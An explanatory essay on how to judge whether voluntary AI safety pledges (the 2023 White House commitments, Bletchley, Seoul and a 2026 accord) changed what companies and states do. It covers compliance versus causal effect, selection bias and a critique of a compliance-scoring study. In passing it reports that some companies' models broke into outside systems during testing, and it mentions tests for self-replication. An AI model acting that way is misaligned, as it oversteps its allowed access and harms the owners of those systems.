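# How to tell whether non-binding AI commitments changed what states and companies do

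## What it means for a commitment to change behavior

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made public promises about the safety of advanced AI. Most are non-binding, so a state or company that breaks one faces no legal penalty. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hire outside auditors. Governments have promised to study the risks and work together on them. People disagree about whether any of these promises changed what the signatories (the states and companies that publicly joined) did. Part of the disagreement is about facts, because AI companies keep much of what they do private. But a good part comes from confusing whether a signatory's conduct matches its promise with whether that conduct would have been different without the promise.

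### Four commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers needed to run a copy), develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what new models can and cannot do. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

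Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they agreed to cooperate on identifying the risks and on policies to deal with them. The declaration has no deadlines and little that an outsider could count.

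Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the follow-up summit in Seoul. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on May 21, 2024 with sixteen signatories, and had added more by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which is a document describing how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if the risks pass set thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

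On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a document of under 400 words. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Mascellino (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable of their time, are to have internal controls on those models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The original text had no dates, but in December the six companies accepted deadlines of December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors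 to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are still voluntary.

### Compliance and effect

In the study of treaties, *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, which is conformity between an actor's behavior and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the degree to which the rule brings about a desired change in behavior. Effectiveness is a causal claim, so it doesn't follow from compliance, since a state may conform to a rule for unrelated reasons. A more exact term for the causal quantity is the attributable effect, which is the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done without the commitment.

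States can comply fully with a treaty that has no effect on their behavior. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect and whalers changed almost nothing. Even that record was unreliable, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data. Economic collapse can also produce compliance. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell along with output, which put those states in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out. Raustiala expected that compliance to disappear once the economies recovered, unless production methods changed too.

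A law can also change behavior even when people don't fully comply with it. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet air-quality standards under the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year; the estimate for 1999 was fewer than 60. The city was still out of compliance, but its air was much cleaner. Raustiala gives the law some credit, while allowing that other factors may have helped. Similarly, most freeway drivers exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a rule that drivers need only be reasonable, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months, and most of the fast drivers were from out of state. The old limit had apparently affected a small group of drivers a lot and the typical local driver very little.

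A commitment's compliance rate may not match its effect on behavior. The difference depends on how demanding the standard is compared with the baseline, meaning behavior before the commitment. Suppose ten AI companies each run two safety tests on every new model. If they all pledge to run two tests, compliance is 100% but their behavior hasn't changed. If they instead pledge to run twenty and each runs twelve as a result, compliance is zero, but every new model gets ten more tests than it would have had.

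Before interpreting a compliance figure, one has to check what the commitment covers. In the 2023 White House commitments, any item that mentions particular models applies only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. No released model fell under those items on the day of signing. A company that never built a more powerful model could satisfy them without doing anything, while for a company at the frontier they would start to apply with its next major release.

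"Behavior" can also mean several things. A signatory can publish a document, change what its staff do, or make some harm less likely, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. For example, companies promised in 2026 to hire an external auditor, and anyone can check in January whether a company has announced one. Showing a change in practice requires evidence that the auditor gets real access, finds faults and sees the company repair them. Stan notes that the deadlines don't cover when the auditors must finish their work. Showing a reduction in risk requires evidence that the company's models then break into fewer outside systems. The French lawyer Eric Barbry, whom AFP interviewed for New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), doubted that an audit would stop such incidents.

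The 2023 text has the same gap. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release one. A company could test thoroughly, publish what it found and release the model regardless of the results without breaking its promise.

Raustiala judges a treaty's effectiveness by whether it produces observable, desired changes in behavior. He does not require it to solve the underlying problem, as many people would, because so many other forces affect a complex problem that analysts often cannot isolate the treaty's effect. This measure also suits AI commitments because the worst harms they address have not occurred, so nobody can count a reduction in them. Intrusions by AI models into outside systems can be counted, but only when a company notices and discloses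 them, so an honest new monitoring team could raise the count by finding more incidents.

### What the gap between signers and non-signers contains

Statisticians usually define a commitment's effect on a company using two potential outcomes for a given action, such as publishing a safety framework. Y₁ is what the company does if it signs the commitment, and Y₀ is what it does if nobody makes the commitment. Each equals 1 if the company acts and 0 if it does not, and the effect is Y₁ − Y₀. For a signatory, researchers see Y₁ but never Y₀, the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

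The obvious way to estimate it is to look at companies that did not sign, the comparison group. Write S₁ for the share of signers that acted, S₀ for the share of those same signers that would have acted without the commitment, and N₀ for the share of non-signers that acted. Assume for now that the commitment had no influence on the non-signers. Then:

S₁ − N₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − N₀)

The left side is the observable gap. On the right, S₁ − S₀ is the average effect on signers, and S₀ − N₀ is the selection effect, the difference between the two groups that would have existed anyway. The equation only subtracts S₀ and adds it back, so any dispute is over the size of S₀.

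Suppose 8 of 10 signers act and 2 of 10 non-signers do. The gap is 60 percentage points, and it would be accurate to write in a press release that signers were four times as likely to act. Now suppose 7 of the 10 signers would have acted without any commitment. The effect on signers is then 80 − 70 = 10 points. The other 70 − 20 = 50 points, five-sixths of the gap, are a selection effect, meaning that signers were already more likely to act than non-signers.

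Other values of S₀ fit the same observations equally well:

| Signers who would have acted anyway | Observed gap | Effect on signers | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 60 points | 60 points | 0 points |
| 5 of 10 | 60 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| 7 of 10 | 60 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| 8 of 10 | 60 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| 9 of 10 | 60 points | −10 points | 70 points |

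The last row is more plausible than it looks. A company might treat signing as an easy substitute for acting, or do less once signing has reduced the pressure on it. Because these are averages, a 10-point effect across ten companies could mean that the commitment led one company to act, or that it led two to act and stopped another from acting.

More data of the same kind will not show which row is correct. A survey of a hundred signers and a hundred non-signers would measure the 60-point gap more precisely, but S₀ would still be unknown. AI pledges also do not have a hundred of either to survey. With the six signatories of 2026, a single company's conduct changes the signers' rate by almost 17 points.

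Raustiala describes two ways to estimate what would have happened without a rule. One is a natural experiment, in which one condition changes while most others stay the same, as when a single state alters its law and its neighbors do not. He calls these rare. The other is careful counterfactual reasoning, in which an analyst makes a best guess at how events would have gone and traces the steps by which the rule is supposed to have worked. Researchers studying AI pledges will mostly use the second method.

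### Rival explanations for a match

When a signatory does what it promised, there are at least four possible explanations other than the promise itself. More than one can be true of the same company.

The arithmetic above illustrates the problem of selection. Signers differ from non-signers, and the difference can account for what they do later. Raustiala observes that states often put off accepting a demanding rule until they are ready to comply, a pattern that fed a long dispute about the International Monetary Fund. Signing patterns in AI suggest something similar. In September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. New Vision lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Russia among those that stayed out. The United States and China are home to most of the companies that such a rule would affect.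 *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed. Whatever kept them from signing may also shape how they handle safety, which makes them a poor stand-in for what the six signatories would have done without the accord.

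A company may also have planned the action already. One of the eight White House commitments announced in July 2023 was to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien see the launch as lending weight to the commitments, and it does show that four signatories did what they had promised. But companies can't set up a joint body from nothing in five days, so the work had begun before the signing, and it is unclear what prompted it. The same doubt applies to the 2026 document. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised them before.

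Confounders are other causes that act on the same behavior at about the same time. There were many in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during testing. OpenAI faced a class action over one such break-in, Duball reports, and Anthropic was warning prospective investors about unpredictable legal claims. If one of these companies has a new model-safety team by January, the accord may have caused it, but so may the general counsel's worry about another lawsuit. The same incidents probably also led to the accord, which makes its effects even harder to separate from theirs.

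Finally, the drafters may have written the text to match existing practice, as with the whaling quota. Raustiala expects this wherever the parties to an agreement write its terms and nobody can impose terms on them, because they can ensure compliance by setting a standard that everyone can readily meet. Company pledges fit that description at least as well as treaties do. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the 2026 accord to Meta's chief executive. According to Stan, he also circulated the draft, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape. Authorship is only grounds for suspicion, since a chief executive might well draft a promise that his own company would have to stretch to keep. Comparing each item in the text with what each signatory was doing the month before would show whether the pledge asked for anything new.

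How much each explanation threatens a study depends on what the study compares. Following signatories from before to after signing avoids bias from fixed differences between signers and others, since each company serves as its own baseline, but any confounder that arises around the signing date can be mistaken for an effect of the commitment. Comparing signers with non-signers at one moment avoids bias from shocks that affect both groups equally, but it is highly vulnerable to selection, because companies that signed may already have behaved differently. Comparing the change in one group with the change in the other addresses both problems if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is a strong assumption for a handful of companies with very different products and owners.

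### Effects that a comparison can miss

All four explanations tend to make a commitment look more effective than it was. Two other problems can make a real effect look small or nonexistent.

Signatories may prepare before they sign, since governments rarely surprise companies with a pledge. In May 2023, more than two months before the first signing, the President and Vice President called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to talk about responsibility and safeguards. Suppose a company ran no outside red-teaming in January of that year, left the May meeting expecting to have to promise some, had a program running by June and continued it after July. Comparing the company's practice after July with its practice in January would show a change that a comparison with June would miss. The commitment could be credited with that change if the company started the program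 because it expected the pledge.

A company that acts because it expects to sign a commitment looks the same on a timeline as one carrying out existing plans. Both act before signing, but the commitment deserves credit only in the first case. The Frontier Model Forum could be an example of either. An earlier baseline helps distinguish them, as do dated records or interviews that show why the work began. If the press accounts are right, the problem should be smaller for the 2026 text, because the idea was about a week old when the six signed it. That left them little time to prepare for that document in particular, though they may already have been responding to the incidents.

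The other problem is influence on non-signers. The decomposition above assumed that companies outside the commitment behave as if it did not exist. They may not. A rival copies what the signatories publish, customers start to ask every supplier for the same assurances, and staff who change jobs take their habits with them. Ownership can carry influence too, and Microsoft, which did not sign in 2026, holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which did. To allow for this, let N₁ be the share of non-signers that act in the world where the commitment exists, and keep N₀ for the world where it does not:

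S₁ − N₁ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − N₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Suppose that without the commitment, 3 of 10 signers and 3 of 10 non-signers would have acted, so there is no selection. With the commitment, 8 of 10 signers and 6 of 10 non-signers act. The commitment raises the share that acts by 50 percentage points among signers and 30 among non-signers, but the observed gap between the groups is only 20 points. A researcher who treated this gap as the effect would miss more than half of the change among signers and all of the change among non-signers.

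The gap between signers and non-signers can also overstate the effect on signers. This happens if non-signers take advantage of their rivals' caution and do less than they otherwise would have, which makes N₁ − N₀ negative. The gap is hard to compute for the Bletchley Declaration because so many countries with serious AI programs signed it that few comparable ones remain outside.

### Why both sides cite the same figures

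The international law scholar Louis Henkin famously wrote that countries nearly always follow international law and keep their promises under it. He meant this as evidence that international law matters. Raustiala points out that it supports the opposite view equally well, because if states agree only to what they already do, they will comply almost perfectly even though the law has changed nothing. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made this argument about treaty compliance in 1996.

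Compliance rates alone do not settle whether a commitment changed what AI companies do. Defenders of the commitments can read a high rate as companies keeping their word without a court to make them, while sceptics can answer that the companies promised what they were going to do anyway. If the rate is low, sceptics see broken promises, but defenders can cite Los Angeles to argue that a demanding standard may change conduct a great deal even if nobody meets it. Researchers who scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments found an average of roughly half, which both sides can interpret in their favour.

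Both sides have reasonable positions. Defenders argue that a promise without penalties might still work because it gives staff, journalists and investors a text to hold a company to, and because it can serve as a draft for later law. The 2026 signatories said that it might in time make sense to codify their steps. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, went further, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

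Sceptics point to the lack of an enforcement mechanism. Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. Elon Musk, who signed, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien had wondered how much force such commitments would have without legislation to back them.

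Barbry, for one, holds both views. He asked who would do the punishing, but also told AFP in the New Vision report that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially while calls for regulation are growing louder. This claim can be tested, because it implies that a pledge should change companies' behavior more when a law looks likely than after the threat fades. The test would require measuring the same companies repeatedly, starting before the pledge was under discussion, because a compliance rate from a single date cannot show change.

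## The 2023 White House commitments and what a compliance score measures

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed compliance score for the 2023 White House commitments, though only for a single date, December 31, 2024. The four researchers, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average company passed slightly more than half of the tests, which the researchers had to devise themselves because the White House had set up nothing to monitor the promises. When the first seven companies signed, Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

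### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The White House text mixes specific actions with general statements of purpose, and it has no test for whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into thirty indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording. The commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Each of the sixteen companies gets a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

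A company gets a 1 only if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, product policies and model cards (documents describing what a model can do, where it fails and what it is for). They ignored leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after the cut-off. For each company and indicator, they also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to search for relevant company actions since the beginning of 2023, and checked the pages it returned. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored only the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

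Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team resolved disagreements through discussion. The team also wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up, so the scoring partly shaped the rules.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The mean was 53.3% and the median 50.0%.

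These figures, and those below unless noted, come from the body of the paper in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Other versions differ slightly. The abstract of the same paper has a mean of 54%, while the abstract that Wang and colleagues posted on the conference website has 52%. Even within the body, the scores listed for each company average 52.5%. The missing points are three for Palantir and one for Scale AI, which appear in the full grid of scores but not in the listed totals. The grid is in a longer version, where Wang and colleagues also give a reason for every score. Its averages by commitment vary a great deal:

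| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

### Silence and strict criteria

A score of 0 means that the search found no adequate public evidence, though the company may still have done what it promised. Leaving aside mistaken passes, the share of companies that pass an indicator is the share that act multiplied by the share of those that publish proof. The score for guarding model weights would be 17% if all the signatories guarded them as promised and one in six described how, or if only one in six guarded them and all of those described how.

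The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have a good reason not to tell thieves how they protect their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but reply that the promises were public and prominent, and that companies control their own scores by choosing what to disclose. They add that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company passed, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the companies that didn't disclose their practices have weak security.

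The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The difference comes from how Palantir is scored. In the full grid, the researchers passed Palantir on all three indicators by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. This makes it the only company in the grid with a perfect score on weight security, though the researchers cite no evidence about its security practices. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks and 16.7% if it gets zero. Although the body uses the higher average, the paper also lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero.

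Some companies failed indicators despite publishing relevant evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a 0 because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Palantir, for which the search found no red-teaming, also got a 0. Microsoft published safety results for Phi-4 but failed the indicator on reporting safety evaluations because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The criterion requires tests for severe risks, but the White House text mentions dangerous capabilities as one area such reports should include, and only to the extent that publishing the results is responsible.

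Such strict criteria were hard to avoid, since much of the original wording is too vague to score. The researchers decided that a company could meet the commitment to "protect children" by partnering with a group such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse online. Meta passed because it had such a partnership, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI failed on empowering its trust and safety team because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no team of that name. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers judged that it covered what AI can do and not its nature, limits and impact. Other researchers could reasonably have decided any of these cases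 differently.

The evidence rule can also make a company look better than it is. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. OpenAI passed all three red-teaming indicators based on its own documents, mainly those for a later model, o1. Press reports did not count as evidence, so this one could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

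### Passes that required nothing

Watermarking has by far the highest average score. The researchers gave half of the companies full marks for it because their flagship models produce no sound or images. These eight are Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Full marks make sense as a judgment about compliance, since a company cannot break a promise to label its AI-generated images if it makes none. But these eight scores don't show whether the promise had an effect.

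Adobe and Inflection each passed 11 of 30 indicators, including four on watermarking. Adobe attached a record of origin to images from its Firefly model and formed a coalition on content authenticity with more than 1,500 members. Inflection passed those four by default. Of the 256 passes overall, 36 are defaults. These are 32 on watermarking for these eight companies, one for Amazon, whose flagship produces no audio, and three on weight security for Palantir. Leaving those 36 company-indicator pairs out of the calculation lowers the overall rate only from 53.3% to 49.5%, but lowers Inflection's from 36.7% to 26.9%.

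The researchers did not treat every inapplicable item this way. Inflection ran a pilot bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It passed the indicator on setting up a bounty but failed the one on adding AI systems to an existing bounty, because it had no existing bounty. The White House text joins these two actions with "or". Five companies did one of them, which was all they had promised, and received half marks. Scoring the alternatives as a single indicator raises the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

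All thirty indicators have equal weight, so a commitment's share of the total depends on how many indicators the researchers drew from its wording. Seven cover public reporting and two cover bounties. A company gets the same credit for describing what its model can do as for having a program to detect insider threats. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead gives an average of 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. The overall average stays near half under all of these changes, but the scores of individual companies and commitments are much less stable.

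### How far the two coders agreed

Before any discussion, the two coders had given the same score to 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But two people who scored by tossing coins would agree about half of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

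Chance agreement depends on how often each coder gave a 1, and the paper has no separate figures for the two. Suppose that both gave a 1 at the same rate as the final scores, 53.3%. By chance they would then both give a 1 in 0.533² = 28.4% of pairs and both give a 0 in 0.467² = 21.8%, so they would agree on 50.2%. Then:

κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

So the coders' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of this size moderate and reserve "substantial" for values above about 0.6. The result depends somewhat on the assumed share of pairs each coder passed. Kappa would be 0.42 if both had passed 70%, and 0.53 if one had passed 63% and the other 43%.

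The team settled the other 117 pairs by discussion. These pairs are 24% of the total, so their outcomes could in principle have moved the overall mean by as much as 24 points. The average company had about seven disputed indicators, but OpenAI and Anthropic are only one indicator apart, as are Google and Microsoft. It would be unwise to read much into the order of companies that close together.

The final scores are probably more reliable than a kappa of 0.51 suggests, because the researchers sharpened their criteria along the way. Two new coders could test this by applying the finished criteria to the same documents, since Wang and colleagues released both. A high kappa would still only show that the rules are clear, because any two coders who follow the rule on watermarking will agree that Inflection passes.

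### Early signers and the companies they were

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September average 44.6%. It is tempting to conclude that signing early reflects, or creates, a stronger commitment. But the first group also contains all six members of the Frontier Model Forum:

| Signed | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 6 companies, mean 74.4% | Inflection, 36.7% |
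| September 2023 | none | 8 companies, mean 44.6% |
| July 2024 | none | Apple, 13.3% |

We could separate the effect of early signing from that of Forum membership if some members had signed late or several early signers were outside the Forum. No member signed late, and Inflection is the only early signer outside the Forum. It scored below the average for September signers, so it shows no advantage from early signing alone. That isn't much evidence either way, especially as Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

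Some of the members' advantage comes from the scoring itself. Two indicators measure whether a company shares non-public information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. All six members passed both because they belong to the Forum. Without those two indicators, members average 72.6% and other companies 42.1%, so most of the gap remains.

Forum membership is an imperfect control for the type of company, however, because one of the commitments was to establish or join such a body, and Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024. If signing led them to join, comparing only companies with the same membership status would hide part of the commitment's effect. Traits from before July 2023, such as a company's size or whether it was already training models at the frontier, would be safer controls. Selection also began before any company signed, because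 the White House first approached what its September 2023 announcement called "seven leading AI companies" and brought in others later. Scholars who disagree about whether the International Monetary Fund's rules constrain states have developed statistical estimators for this kind of selection, but sixteen signatories would provide little data for them.

The two groups signed slightly different texts. The July version covered only models more powerful than any on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The September version is easier to trigger, since a company well behind the frontier comes within scope as soon as it improves on its best model. The study scored both groups on their flagships as of December 2024. For a July signer such as Microsoft, whose flagship Phi-4 was designed to be small, the items about particular models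 may not have applied.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the gap exists because the first group's business practices fit the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They also consider whether it exists because early signers had more time to publish documents, but both groups had over 15 months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after making a commitment, on what they did about each item and whether they would have acted differently without the commitment. This would be an improvement, although companies have an interest in giving a flattering answer. Salesforce credited itself with meeting the commitment on outside reporting through a bug bounty that, as far as the researchers could tell, didn't cover its AI systems. Meta counted publishing its models' capabilities and limitations as sharing information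 with others. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that matches each of the company's commitments to actions it has taken, but the page only shows compliance. It would be better evidence of the commitments' effects if it included, for each action, the date the company decided on it and a document from that time explaining why.

### What reviewers found in 2024

Before Wang and colleagues' study, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review marked the commitments' first anniversary by asking the seven original signatories how they had addressed each one. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her survey found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. Their later study is much more detailed and covers more companies, and its findings mostly agree with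 hers. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because both relied on evidence from the companies.

Transformer published a harsher review around the same time, based partly on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices. He thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. His view is compatible with the 53% average from Wang and colleagues because they wrote stricter criteria for many items and counted missing evidence as failure. Stein-Perlman considered the wording on bounties, for example, so loose that a program excluding many problems with models would arguably comply. The same conduct can therefore count as compliance with most of the commitments or with about half of them, depending on the standard.

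The two reviews also disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered issues with its models. Transformer reported that it did not. In the longer version of their study, Wang and colleagues passed OpenAI on both bounty indicators, citing a 2023 company announcement as evidence that it did. The reviews agree on self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself. Transformer found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it, and Wang and colleagues failed both companies on the breadth of their red-teaming partly for that reason. Meta's spokesperson told Transformer that the company tests for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

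Like the later score, these one-year reviews had no baseline, and other government action had begun by then. *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*, a note on the MIT Technology Review survey from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, mentions that an executive order had expanded the scope of the commitments. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, and it remained in force until January 2025. Wang and colleagues, whose cut-off fell just before it ended, class it among mandatory measures. For most of the period they scored, a company that tested a model or reported on it may have been responding to the order.

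### What a 2022 baseline would add

Some of the conduct that earned points in 2024 predated the commitments. Soon after the first signing, the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that several already published some information about them. The reasons behind individual scores show a wider pattern. Wang and colleagues passed Salesforce on protecting children because of a task force described in a 2019 document. Meta's passes on climate research and AI education rest on documents from 2022, as does Scale AI's pass on reporting inappropriate uses. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all passed on external red-teaming because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event held in August 2023, a month before they signed.

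Thirty other passes, out of the 256, are certainly new, because they depend on the Frontier Model Forum, the US AI Safety Institute or that institute's consortium, none of which existed when the first companies signed. The commitments may well have led to these passes, though the case is weaker for some than for others. All sixteen companies passed the indicator on joining a forum because they belong to the consortium, which the government had just created and invited companies to join. Joining was a small change in conduct that many companies might have made without any pledge.

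If someone had scored the same companies on the same indicators at the end of 2022, each company would have a before and an after score on each indicator. Only changes from 0 to 1 could be improvements caused by the commitments. A 1 in both years could reflect an effect only if the company would otherwise have stopped the practice. If the 2022 average had been 45%, the net rise to explain would be about 8 points, and if it had been 15%, about 38 points. The 2022 scores would also predate most of the changes companies made in preparation for signing.

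Even a large rise could have several causes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many companies then brought AI products to market for the first time, with the documents that customers expect. Applying the same indicators to companies that did not sign would help show how much practice changed across the industry. Seven of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had not joined the White House ones: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They would make an awkward comparison group because most are based outside the United States, and Mistral AI and xAI, which were founded in 2023, have no 2022 practices to score.

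Researchers could still rebuild much of the baseline for the signatories, because the evidence rule admits only documents that companies published, and the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages. A team could start from the sources that Wang and colleagues released, find the earliest version of each page that would have earned the point, and then search the archive for older documents that would also have earned it. This new search is necessary because the original instructions to Perplexity excluded information from before 2023. The coders should not know which year a document comes from, because someone who expects improvement may read the older ones more strictly. Hiding the year would mean removing dates and model names, though an experienced coder would often still guess it.

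The result would be most trustworthy where an archived document shows that a policy already existed in 2022. Failing to find one would prove little, because archives are incomplete and, according to Wang and colleagues, companies often remove old documents or bury them deep in their websites. Missing documents would make the 2022 scores too low and so exaggerate the later improvement. Several signatories, including Anthropic, also had no public generative model at the end of 2022, so questions about a flagship model's limitations or intended uses would have no answer for that year. It would be better to leave these questions out than to score them as failures, which would also exaggerate the improvement.

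Public reporting, bounties and education programs usually leave dated documents, so a rebuilt baseline could cover them reasonably well, but it would be of little use for model-weight security. If a company first described its access controls in 2023, an archive could show when the description appeared, but the controls may have been in place for years. Only internal records or the people who ran the systems could show when the controls were introduced.

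## Scoring governments on their G7 promises about AI

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has scored governments on their summit promises every year since 1996. It covers the seven member countries and the European Union. It has published final scores for three promises about AI, and no member failed any of them outright. The reports give a dated public source for each action they count, so outsiders can check the scores. They can see, for example, that Canada's full marks for 2024 depend heavily on programs it had funded before the summit.

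### From communiqué to percentage

Analysts first divide the leaders' documents into separate commitments, using the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment is a public, collective statement of what the members will do, precise enough to measure and worded so that it binds them politically. Analysts count "we pledge" as a commitment but not "we welcome". They usually count a sentence joined by "and" as two commitments, so the totals get large. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) gives a total of 653 for the May 2023 summit, and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives 148 for June 2025.

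The group can't research that many, so in each of these years it scored twenty. Its leaders and partner institutions rank the candidates by importance, coverage of the summit's themes and balance between subjects, among other criteria. They then consider practical matters, such as whether a member could keep the promise within a year and whether reliable information exists.

Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the promise. Scores cover the period from the end of one summit to shortly before the next. Analysts start with governments' own press releases, then turn to international organizations and major news outlets. A member also gets −1 if a thorough search finds nothing, much as silence counted against companies in the White House study.

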